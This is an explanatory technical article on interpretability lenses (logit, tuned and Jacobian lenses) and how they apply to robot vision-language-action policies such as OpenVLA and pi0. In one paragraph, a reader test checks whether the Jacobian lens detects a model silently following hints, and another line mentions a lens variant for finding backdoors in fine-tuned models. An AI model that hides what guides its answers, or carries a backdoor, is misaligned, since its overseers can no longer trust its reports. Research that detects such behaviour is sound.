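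A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. If a tiny increase $\varepsilon$ in entry 5 of an intermediate state raises entry 9 of the final state by $3\varepsilon$, the Jacobian has a 3 in row 9, column 5. For a layer $\ell$, the lens uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

and the reading is

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

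The average covers every position $t$ where the state could change, every position $t' \geq t$ where the effect could appear, and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. Because later positions count, a word can score highly if the model might say it a few sentences later, even if it is not about to say it. Averaging over texts removes effects that depend on one particular context, leaving the words that a state generally disposes the model to say.

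This procedure does not optimize the lens to match the model's output. Most of the computation goes into the derivatives, which take one backward pass per text for each dimension of the state. The GPT-2 described earlier would need 1,600 passes per text, although computers can process them in batches. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, the result is the logit lens.

In the rotated toy model, the later layers rotate the state back and then add (2, 0). The derivative of a constant is zero, so the Jacobian contains only the rotation. The Jacobian lens therefore corrects the coordinates but leaves out the (2, 0) that the later layers add. It recovers (0.5, 1) and reads "dog", while a fully trained tuned lens reads "cat".

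Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a similar explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write. A trained map predicts what the final layer usually contains when the model represents basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative describes the effect of representing basketball very slightly more strongly, which is too small a change to trigger much further computation.

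The toy example is an easier case for the method than a real network would be, because the later update is constant and disappears from the derivative. If later layers compute something roughly proportional to the state, the derivative includes that too. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well the Jacobian lens excludes what later layers compute.

### Comparisons with the other lenses

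Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. They collected six kinds of prompts in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that neither appears in the text nor is the next word. They checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and associations, and substantial on the other four, which included planned rhymes and the order of arithmetic operations.

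The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on two of the six, partly because of the choice of test. On those two, the model's next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token had little chance of naming the concept.

One prompt required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but returned fragments such as "vah" in layers before the 58% mark. This is direct evidence that the tuned lens can skip an intermediate step.

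In the first third of the model, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the others there, but Gurnee and colleagues traced nearly all of that advantage to its constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the text. Without the constant, its readings were almost identical to the logit lens's. Such a constant may also explain some of the common words that Gupta and colleagues saw in early layers with a tuned lens, though they studied other models.

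The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged by how closely they match the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's low agreement as an advantage, because they want to see intermediate steps. Comparing lenses by next-token accuracy therefore tests the Jacobian lens on something it was not built to do.

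They still found the logit lens very useful in practice. In later layers it captured much of the same content, and near the final layer all three lenses converged on the next token.

### Interventions with the Jacobian lens

Each vocabulary item has a corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$, and this row is a direction in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to exchange one concept for another. They put the directions for the two words side by side in a matrix $V$, read the state's coordinates along them as $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, and swapped the two numbers:

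$$h' = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c)$$

The rest of the state does not change.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

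The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediates took effect in earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then computes its number of legs.

They also built directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states over suitable prompts. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers, compared with 28% for the remainder. The lens therefore seems to find directions that are unusually important for this kind of reasoning.

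Results were less consistent when a single swap had to work across many questions. For example, Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. Of 192 such swaps, 76 gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the swap was applied at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens readings before the swap.

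Another experiment shows why lens readings should be checked with interventions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then replaced the direction for that language with the direction for another, such as French. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in both tasks, although the model depended on that direction only when naming an author.

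In tests by Gurnee and colleagues on two-step questions, removing a logit-lens or tuned-lens direction had about half the effect of removing a Jacobian-lens direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far when it states that the logit lens and tuned lens are largely useless for interventions.

The lens has other limits that its developers acknowledge. It can display only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but does not show how they relate. Some readings make no sense to a human, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognise.

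### Independent checks since July 2026

In his review, Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He found the comparison of lenses persuasive and would now choose the Jacobian lens over the logit lens, partly because it takes little compute. Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten text samples were enough for it to beat the other two lenses.

He also notes in his review that versions of the lens that count effects at only one position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests, so most of the gain comes from including later positions. Correcting the coordinates may matter less than the comparison with the logit lens suggests, although Gurnee and colleagues told him that even the one-position version looked better in earlier layers. He adds that on some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate,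 which weakens the evidence for separate steps in those cases. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there.

A reader of the review tested whether the lens could detect that a Qwen2.5-7B model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a classifier based on word counts in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the test did not show that the lens was better than reading the transcript.

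*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, gives an example on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. For the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This is weak evidence because it comes from one prompt, but the difference is in the direction that Gurnee and colleagues reported.

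The clearest negative result for the Jacobian lens is *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This measure favours the logit lens, as the original paper also found, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, where it should have had an advantage.

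The replication used only 30 to 150 text samples, but ten were enough on Sonnet 4.5, so sample size alone is not a convincing explanation for the lens's poor results. The first positions of each text may have contributed. Leaving out the first 32 improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did far better. A similar exclusion had made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5. The lens may need different settings on small models, or those models may contain little intermediate reasoning to find.

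The same test showed that much of the logit lens's apparent success at the first layer tested came from favouring common words. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed score to each token, which tends to be higher for common words (a correlation of 0.656 with log-frequency). Subtracting this score worsened the right token's typical rank at that layer from 43 to 910.

A test on hallucinated objects found no advantage for the Jacobian lens. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, was asked whether each of 39 pictures contained an object that was not there, and it wrongly answered yes every time. Its hidden states at the image positions still separated real objects from absent ones. With the Jacobian lens, objects in the picture had a median rank of 16 among 32,000 tokens, while absent objects had a median rank of 111 if the question named them and 430 if it did not. The plain logit lens showed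 the same separation, with ranks of about 11, 282 and 3,142.

The Jacobian lens did help in LLaVA's vision encoder, which has no vocabulary of its own. Unembedding the encoder's intermediate states directly gave results at chance. Mapping them through a Jacobian from the encoder to the language model's vocabulary often identified the right word among 45 candidates, but only after averaging over the image patches and correcting for words that scored highly on every picture.

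*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes a filtered variant, the J++-lens, for finding backdoors in fine-tuned models. Which of the three existing lenses to use depends mainly on the question being asked.

| Lens | Question it answers | What is trained or estimated | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | What would the model output if no later layer added anything? | Nothing | Noisy in early layers; biased towards some tokens; on some models it returns the input token or nonsense |
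| Tuned lens | What is the model likely to output in the end, given this state? | A matrix and a constant for each layer, trained to match the final output | Can skip intermediate steps and report an answer that later layers have yet to compute |
| Jacobian lens | Which tokens does this state generally make more likely, now or later? | A matrix for each layer, averaged from derivatives over a sample of text | Noisy in roughly the first third of the model; names only single-token concepts; poor at predicting the next token |

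## Reading actions from intermediate layers when the output is a token or a direct regression

The logit lens needs an output layer with a fixed set of labelled outputs, but the labels do not have to be words. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applies the method to vision transformers that sort images into classes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and holds a vector, called a hidden state, for each patch and for one extra position, the class token. After the last layer, a matrix with one row per class turns the class token's hidden state into a score for each class, such as "zebra".

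Vilas and colleagues multiplied the hidden states at every position and layer by this matrix. They scored each reading by the rank of the correct class:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

With 1,000 classes, a correct class in 11th place scores 0.99. The average score rose with depth in all seven networks they tested.

Most of these networks had used the matrix only on the class token during training, but it often gives the correct class at patches too. At the last layer, the correct class came first at 61% of patches in the network that Vilas and colleagues studied most closely, and at 52% to 90% across all seven. Blocking attention between patches reduced the 61% to 0.1%, so these readings depend almost entirely on context from other patches. Some correct readings came from the background alone: after the researchers removed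 every patch that showed the object, the correct class still came first at 39% of the remaining patches, down from 56%. A correct reading at a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch shows the object.

They also trained linear classifiers on the hidden states. In some inner layers, these identified the class more accurately than the projection did, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches the network relied on, while maps based on the projection did. The comparison is slightly uneven because those maps also used gradients, but the result is still a reason to prefer the network's own output matrix where one exists.

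### Action tokens in OpenVLA

A robot command consists of real numbers, but OpenVLA outputs tokens from a finite vocabulary. For each coordinate, it therefore divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Leaving out the extremes prevents a few outliers from making the bins too wide. If the range is rescaled to [−1, 1], each bin is about 0.0078 wide.

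The Llama tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens, which is too few for the 256 action tokens. *OpenVLA* therefore overwrites the last 256 tokens in the vocabulary, which are also the least used. All seven action coordinates share these tokens, so the same token can mean a small shift for one coordinate and a small rotation for another.

OpenVLA then trains on next-token prediction, with a loss that counts only the action tokens. Its output layer has the same form as GPT-2's, so the logit lens needs only small changes. First compute the logits $z^{(\ell)}$ from the state after layer $\ell$ as usual. Then keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of 256 action tokens and renormalise:

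$$q_b^{(\ell)} = \frac{e^{z_b^{(\ell)}}}{\sum_{b' \in \mathcal{A}} e^{z_{b'}^{(\ell)}}}$$

The result is a probability for each bin. The mode is the bin with the highest probability. If $c_b$ is the centre of bin $b$, the expected value is

$$\bar a^{(\ell)} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} q_b^{(\ell)} c_b$$

To read a coordinate, the lens has to be applied at the position where the model predicts it. According to *VLA-Trace* (2026), OpenVLA receives the image patches followed by a text template that asks what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. The model predicts the first coordinate at the end of this template and each later coordinate at the position of the previous action token. A reading for the third coordinate therefore depends on the values chosen for the first two.

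The action tokens' total probability before renormalisation is also worth recording, because a middle layer could give 99% of its probability to ordinary words and renormalising the rest would still produce a neat distribution over movements. For comparison, Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, so the 256 action tokens would have 0.8% of the total if all tokens were equally likely.

Some measures that work for words are misleading for action bins. Suppose a middle layer puts all its probability on bin 100 and the final layer puts all of it on bin 101. The top tokens differ and the KL divergence is infinite, yet the two movements are almost identical. A better measure accounts for the distance between bins, such as the difference between the expected values.

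This version of the lens follows from OpenVLA's design, but there seems to be no published test of it across OpenVLA's layers. All the failures seen in language models could occur here, including a change of basis between layers and a bias towards certain tokens. Results from one scene also may not carry over to another. In *Encoded but Unused*, the plate became readable only in the middle layers, while image patches for a hat and a bowl already gave the right word in the earliest layers.

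### Two possible movements

The distribution over bins is most useful when the policy has several good options. In the earlier example of a robot that can pass a bottle on either side, suppose a middle layer gives half its probability to the bin near −0.4 (left) and half to the bin near +0.4 (right). The expected value is

$$0.5 \times (-0.4) + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0$$

This would send the gripper straight at the bottle, although the lens gives that movement zero probability. The full distribution shows both options.

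The mode can mislead in a different way. If one layer puts 51% of the probability on the left and 49% on the right, and the next layer reverses these numbers, the mode jumps from −0.4 to +0.4. A plot of the mode would suggest a large change in the predicted action between the two layers, although only 2% of the probability moved. The expected value hardly changes, from −0.008 to +0.008, but it doesn't show that there are two options.

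Once OpenVLA emits the token for left or right, that token becomes part of its input. The lens may then show only one option for the remaining coordinates, even if left and right were equally probable before the token was emitted. To see the alternatives, a researcher has to apply the lens at the first coordinate where they differ, or run the model again with the other token substituted.

### Compressed tokens in π0-FAST

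Binning each number separately becomes impractical for robots that need many commands a second. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-armed robot folding shirts, which needs 50 commands a second with 14 numbers each, so one second of movement takes 700 tokens. Successive commands are also so similar that a model can reach a low training loss by copying the latest token. The paper's tokenizer, also called FAST, reduces the 700 tokens to 53 on average.

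FAST normalises each coordinate and then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a curve as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. The low frequencies describe the overall shape of the movement and the high ones its sudden changes. FAST multiplies the coefficients of these waves by 10 and rounds them, so most become zero. It lists the resulting integers starting with the lowest frequency of every coordinate. Byte-pair encoding, a method for building language models' vocabularies, then merges common sequences of integers into single tokens.

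For example, suppose one coordinate stays at −0.4 for ten commands. With the standard orthonormal form of the transform, its lowest-frequency coefficient is $-0.4 \times \sqrt{10} \approx -1.26$. After scaling and rounding, this becomes −13, and the other nine coefficients are zero. If the coordinate stayed at +0.4 instead, the first integer would be 13.

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that produces these tokens through its language model's unembedding. The logit lens can therefore rank them at every layer, but a single token is hard to interpret. One token might combine the −13 with coefficients for several other coordinates, and many different tokens might contain a −13. To find the probability of moving left, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. An expected value over token numbers would be meaningless because the numbers have no order.

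The meaning of a token also depends on the tokens before it. Each token covers a varying number of coefficients, so the same token can describe different coordinates or frequencies in different chunks. Replacing one token in a finished sequence with the lens's top prediction from a middle layer shifts all later coefficients to the wrong places if the two tokens cover different numbers of coefficients. The first few tokens are probably the most informative to read, since they contain the lowest frequencies, which describe the general shape of the movement.

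### Feed-forward weights read as tokens

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the unembedding to read a policy's weights instead of its hidden states. The output of a feed-forward network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

The activations $f_i(x)$ depend on the input $x$, while the value vectors $v_i$ are fixed rows of a weight matrix. Since the network adds this sum to the residual stream, the unembedding can turn each value vector into a list of the tokens it promotes. The method needs no robot data. Häon and colleagues chose it over sparse autoencoders partly because sparse autoencoders learn their own set of directions, which takes a lot of data.

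They first asked whether robot training had destroyed the concepts that the model learned from images and text. They drew 10 random value vectors from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind π0, and 10 from each layer of the robot policy. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. The proportion of interpretable vectors was similar in the two models. One vector in the robot policy promoted words such as "tough" and "strongest", and another promoted Spanish given names.

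This suggests that much of the original vocabulary survives, although the policy now outputs only action tokens. But four tokens out of 30 is a lenient criterion, and it depends on what a human reader recognises as a pattern. Repeating the count on random directions would show how many patterns occur by chance. Even if a concept survives, the policy may not use it. For example, the vector for Spanish names probably has little effect when a robot picks up a plate.

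Häon and colleagues also counted action tokens among the top 100 tokens of each value vector. In both OpenVLA and π0, action tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few percent in every layer. For OpenVLA, this share is above the 0.8% expected if all tokens were equally likely. The researchers conclude that the models compute the movement from the earliest layers onwards, without a sharp switch from understanding the task to controlling the robot.

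The count supports this conclusion only weakly. It shows what a layer could add, but not how often the relevant activations are large. It also depends on the unembedding giving correct readings in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable.

Fine-tuning on a particular robot mainly affected the action tokens. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Nearly all the most significant changes in the value vectors involved action tokens, and the fine-tuned model favoured some of these tokens much more than others. Words common in the DROID instructions appeared only 1.2 times as often as before.

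### Steering with value vectors

To test whether these concepts affect behaviour, Häon and colleagues set the activations of selected value vectors to a constant, regardless of the input. In OpenVLA, they chose groups of 10 or 20 vectors whose top tokens related to "fast" or "slow" and tried constants from 2 to 20. They ran each setting ten times on each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks.

The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the fast groups than with the slow ones. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so the effect was negligible in at least one setting. The comparison does not show how far either group differed from normal behaviour, and a longer movement does not mean that the robot still completed its task.

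Another experiment varied the depth of the intervention. An automatic procedure grouped vectors with similar top tokens and selected the group closest to "up". It did this separately for the first half of the layers, the second half and the whole model. The average displacements were 0.007, 0.086 and 0.098 respectively. The difference between the second half and the whole model was negligible. (These figures are for the y axis. Work on LIBERO usually gives height as z, so the movement may not have been upward.)

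Häon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that concepts of motion are concentrated in the later layers. Alternatively, the unembedding could have decoded the early vectors incorrectly, in which case the early group might not represent "up" at all. Because each group contained different vectors, the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

They also steered a real UR5 robot arm. They fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin into a basket at three heights and 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal onto a plate at three speeds, with instructions that never mentioned height or speed. They then chose six vectors whose top ten tokens contained the most relevant words ("low" or "high" for height, "slow" and "safe" or "fast" and "risk" for speed) and set their activations to 10.

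The "low" vectors gave the lowest trajectories, and the "slow" vectors gave the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference compared with no steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the normal movement may already count as high and fast for the model. Imprecise token labels may also be a reason. One of the "low" vectors promoted "low" and "high" almost equally, so it may represent height in general.

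Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering, and activating six random vectors had almost none. These baselines make it more likely that the choice of vectors mattered. However, only one random set was tested, so we don't know how much the results vary between random sets. In the speed test, the robot executed only the unsteered commands, while the steered models predicted what they would have done, so only the height test shows that steering changed how the robot moved.

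Häon and colleagues often call their second model π0, but the model on the robot was π0-FAST, which outputs tokens. The results therefore do not cover the flow-matching version of π0, whose action head has no unembedding.

### Regression heads

OpenVLA-OFT has no action tokens to read, but its regression head, a small non-linear network $g$, also accepts the states of earlier layers:

$$a^{(\ell)} = g(h_\ell)$$

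The result is a movement in the robot's own units, but it is harder to trust than a logit lens reading. Training fitted $g$ only to final states, and a non-linear network can behave unpredictably on other inputs. A learned translator for each layer, as in the tuned lens, might map intermediate states into the coordinates of the final states, but it could also produce a movement that the model computes only in later layers.

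Kim and colleagues explain that OpenVLA-OFT receives empty embeddings at the positions where it will produce its actions, and fills them in parallel. Information about the image and instruction reaches these positions only through attention, so before the first layer $g$ would return the same movement for every image and instruction.

Because the head gives no probabilities, its reading can also be ambiguous. Its absolute-error loss treats the bottle example in a surprising way. If half the demonstrations have the value −0.4 and half have +0.4, any prediction $a$ between the two has the same expected error:

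$$0.5\,(a + 0.4) + 0.5\,(0.4 - a) = 0.4$$

The loss is the same for going left, going right or hitting the bottle. But if 60% of the demonstrations go left, the best prediction is exactly −0.4, which does not reflect the option of going right. A reading of 0 could mean that the robot should stay still or that two opposite movements are equally good.

A nonlinear head also prevents exact attribution. With an unembedding and a fixed normalisation, the contributions of the model's components add up to the logit. Suppose instead that the head computes $\max(0, s - 1)$, where $s$ is the sum of two components' contributions, each 0.8. The output is 0.6, and removing either contribution lowers it to 0, so there is no unique way to divide the 0.6 between them.

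Some regression policies keep an unembedding, but its output does not indicate the movement. *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Taherin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to emit one special token for a whole action chunk. A non-linear head then maps the last hidden state at that token to 8 or 16 commands at once. A logit lens could show at which layer the special token becomes the top prediction, but not where the robot is about to go, because the token is the same for every movement.

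### Physical quantities in OpenVLA-OFT

A researcher may want to know about the robot's surroundings as well as its next command. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the rows of an unembedding provide ready-made directions for words, but a VLA model has no equivalent for the future value of a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug. Researchers have to learn such directions from labelled data.

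The future height also depends on what the robot does. Jeong and colleagues therefore use a linear probe whose direction $\gamma$ changes with the action chunk $u$ under consideration:

$$\hat\psi(x, u) = \langle \lambda(x), \gamma(u) \rangle$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the policy's internal representation in physical state $x$, and $\hat\psi$ is the predicted quantity after the robot executes $u$. The paper proves that a representation with this property exists for a broad class of physical systems. The proof does not show that training produces one, so the paper also tests OpenVLA-OFT.

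The test used one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. Jeong and colleagues collected last-layer hidden states in 788 situations and executed 32 candidate chunks per situation in 404 of them. They measured the probes by $R^2$, the share of variance a probe explains, on held-out episodes. A probe that predicted how far a chunk would move each mug scored 0.90 to 0.98. A simpler probe, which assumed a chunk has the same effect in every situation, scored 0.80 to 0.95.

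The hidden states therefore contain information about how an action's effect depends on the situation. However, the probe receives the candidate action as an input, so its accuracy does not mean that the policy itself predicted the outcome. Some predictions were also much worse than others. For the mugs' final positions, the full probe explained about 95% of the variance in height but only 59% for one horizontal coordinate of the yellow-and-white mug.

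Jeong and colleagues then tried to change these quantities by shifting the last-layer state before it entered the head. A non-linear head does not allow exact attribution, but its derivative shows how a small change in the state affects the movement. They combined this derivative with the probe to find a steering direction. In 138 of 140 held-out cases, the chosen quantity rose steadily as they shifted the state along that direction.

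For the height of the white mug, the difference between steering up and steering down was 12.9 mm, as large as with a direction computed from the simulator. The probe's direction without the head's derivative gave only 2.1 mm. The direction that best read the mug's current height gave −2.2 mm, the opposite of the intended effect. A direction that reads a quantity well can still control it poorly, because the head may respond differently to it.

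In a longer run, Jeong and colleagues applied the steering every time the policy planned a new chunk. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 9 cm from the white mug when steered towards it, 11.8 cm without steering and 20 cm when steered away. Steering towards the other mug shifted the path by a few centimetres, but the robot still went to the white mug first. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept. Because the steering acted on the state that the head normally receives, the results do not show whether the same head would give meaningful movements from earlier layers.

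## What flow-matching and diffusion action heads do not provide

The flow-matching heads of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 output a velocity, which is a correction to a noisy action chunk, rather than a movement. A short formula converts each velocity into an estimate of the final action, but this estimate is an average and can be a movement that no demonstration contains.

### From velocity to action

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, start each training example with a chunk $a$ of 50 commands from a demonstration. They draw a chunk $\varepsilon$ of random numbers from a normal distribution, choose a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

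$$x = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau a$$

As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, the noisy chunk $x$ moves in a straight line from pure noise $\varepsilon$ to the demonstrated chunk $a$, at the constant velocity $a - \varepsilon$. The network learns to predict this velocity from $x$, $\tau$, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles.

It cannot predict the velocity exactly, because it sees only the mixture. *Flow2GAN* (2025), a paper on generating audio, points out that the same $x$ can come from different pairs of noise and data, each with its own velocity. The training loss is the squared error, which is lowest when the network outputs the average of these velocities. *Transition Flow Matching* (2026) gives the general result, which here becomes

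$$v(x,\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\,a - \varepsilon \mid x\,]$$

The average covers all pairs that could have produced $x$, weighted by their probability. (The images and the instruction are fixed, and the formula leaves them out.)

Each denoising step then moves the chunk, which starts as pure noise, a little way along the predicted velocity:

$$x_{\tau+\delta} = x_\tau + \delta\, v(x_\tau,\tau)$$

π0 and π0.5 take ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on the first version of NVIDIA's policy, reports that four steps worked well on all its robots. The starting noise is the only random part of this procedure.

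The velocity also gives an estimate of the finished action. For any single pair of noise and action,

$$x + (1-\tau)(a-\varepsilon) = (1-\tau)\varepsilon + \tau a + (1-\tau)a - (1-\tau)\varepsilon = a$$

Averaging both sides over all the pairs that could have produced $x$ gives

$$x + (1-\tau)\,v(x,\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid x\,]$$

The left side uses only the noisy chunk and the network's output, and the right side is the average of the actions still possible given that noisy chunk. This identity is exact only for a perfectly trained network. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) uses the same identity to turn a flow-matching model into a denoiser, a network that estimates clean data from noisy data.

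Real networks differ from this ideal partly because of how they are trained. *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning* (2026) notes that standard training evaluates each prediction at one randomly chosen time, on a fresh mixture of noise and data. The network is never trained on an $x$ from its own previous step. When it generates a movement, every step after the first takes such an $x$ as input, so errors can accumulate.

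Anyone who applies the formula also has to check its sign. The papers on π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1 all print the target as $\varepsilon - a$, but their update rule adds the network's output to the noisy chunk, which moves the chunk towards the action only if the output is $a - \varepsilon$. Wulff and Cangelosi give the target as $a - \varepsilon$ for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The printed sign would be right if time ran from the action to the noise, as it does in *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026).

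### Two equally likely actions

Suppose an action is a single number and the demonstrations for a scene contain −1 and +1 equally often. At $\tau = 0$, the noisy action contains no information about the demonstrated one, so the estimate is the average of the two, 0, whatever the noise.

Now suppose that $x = 0.3$ at $\tau = 0.5$. This value could have come from the action +1 and noise of −0.4, which gives a velocity of 1.4. It could also have come from the action −1 and noise of 1.6, which gives a velocity of −2.6. Noise near −0.4 is about 3.3 times as likely as noise near 1.6, so the probabilities of the two actions are 0.768 and 0.232. The average velocity is

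$$0.768 \times 1.4 + 0.232 \times (-2.6) \approx 0.47$$

and the estimated action is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.47 \approx 0.54$. (With the wrong sign, it would be 0.06.) For this example there is also a general formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,a \mid x\,] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau x}{(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ and $x = 0.3$ this is $\tanh(0.6)$, which is again about 0.54. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches one of the two actions.

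Four steps from a starting noise of 0.49 give these values:

| Time τ | Noisy action x | Velocity v | Estimated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | −0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | | |

The noisy action first moves towards the average of the two options and only later towards one of them. Halfway through denoising, the estimated action is 0.54. No demonstration contains this movement, and the policy would never make it if it took small enough denoising steps. A lens on OpenVLA's action tokens could have shown both options and their probabilities.

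The steps have to be small. The last step covers all the remaining time, so the final action equals the last estimate. A policy that took one step from $\tau = 0$ would therefore always output 0. Even with four steps, starting noise very close to zero can produce an action between the options. For example, noise of 0.05 leads to a final action of 0.50. With ten steps this almost never happens.

The estimate is also not a forecast of what the policy will do. It averages over the training pairs that fit the current $x$, while the policy follows one fixed path from $x$. Each step moves $x$ part of the way towards an estimate that is either 0 or has the same sign as $x$, so a positive start never leads to a negative action. The starting noise therefore determines whether the action will be −1 or +1, even while the estimate is still 0.

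How often this matters on a real robot depends on how much the demonstrations vary within a scene. Black and colleagues suspect that a robot's observation usually limits the sensible actions far more than a caption limits the images it could describe. They therefore consider predicting the average action from an observation a hard and important part of the task, and they train more at high noise levels, with about 65% of training examples at $\tau$ below 0.5. If they are right, the first estimate may often be close to a real movement. This seems especially plausible for LIBERO, where the image alone largely determines the movement in many scenes. Where the demonstrations diverge, as with the two ways around a bottle, the average could be badly misleading. A researcher can check for this by generating action chunks from many noise samples and looking at their spread.

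### Heads that predict noise

Many diffusion heads learn to predict the noise $\hat\varepsilon$ instead of the velocity. With the same mixture of noise and action, *D-Flow* (2024) gives the conversion $v = (x - \hat\varepsilon)/\tau$. The estimated action is then

$$\hat a = \frac{x - (1-\tau)\,\hat\varepsilon}{\tau}$$

In the example with $x = 0.3$, the average noise is about 0.06, and the formula again gives 0.54. Classical diffusion often uses other weights for the action and the noise, which don't have to add up to 1. The algebra is the same with those weights in place of $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

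Noise-predicting and velocity-predicting heads contain the same information when they are perfectly trained, but their errors affect the estimated action differently. At $\tau = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 in the predicted noise changes the estimated action by 0.09, while the same error in a predicted velocity changes it by 0.009. At $\tau = 0$, converting the noise to an action requires dividing by zero. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes such singularities at both ends of the process. For a head that predicts the clean action, the same problem arises near $\tau = 1$, when its output is converted to a velocity. Intermediate layers were never optimized to give accurate outputs, so reading them through a noise-predicting head is likely to be especially unreliable in the earliest denoising steps.

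### What makes an unembedding easy to read

Six properties of GPT-2's output layer make the logit lens easy to interpret: a direct path from every layer to the output, one fixed linear map after normalisation, named outputs, a probability distribution, a single forward pass per token, and a target to check a reading against.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* makes a similar argument about interpretability tools in general. It calls properties like these conveniences of one architecture and names five: one residual stream, one unembedding matrix, homogeneous layers, a single forward pass per output, and a verifiable target token. It lists seven cautions (A1 to A7) and sorts VLA models into seven architecture types by which cautions they break. A policy loses between two and six of the conveniences, depending on its design.

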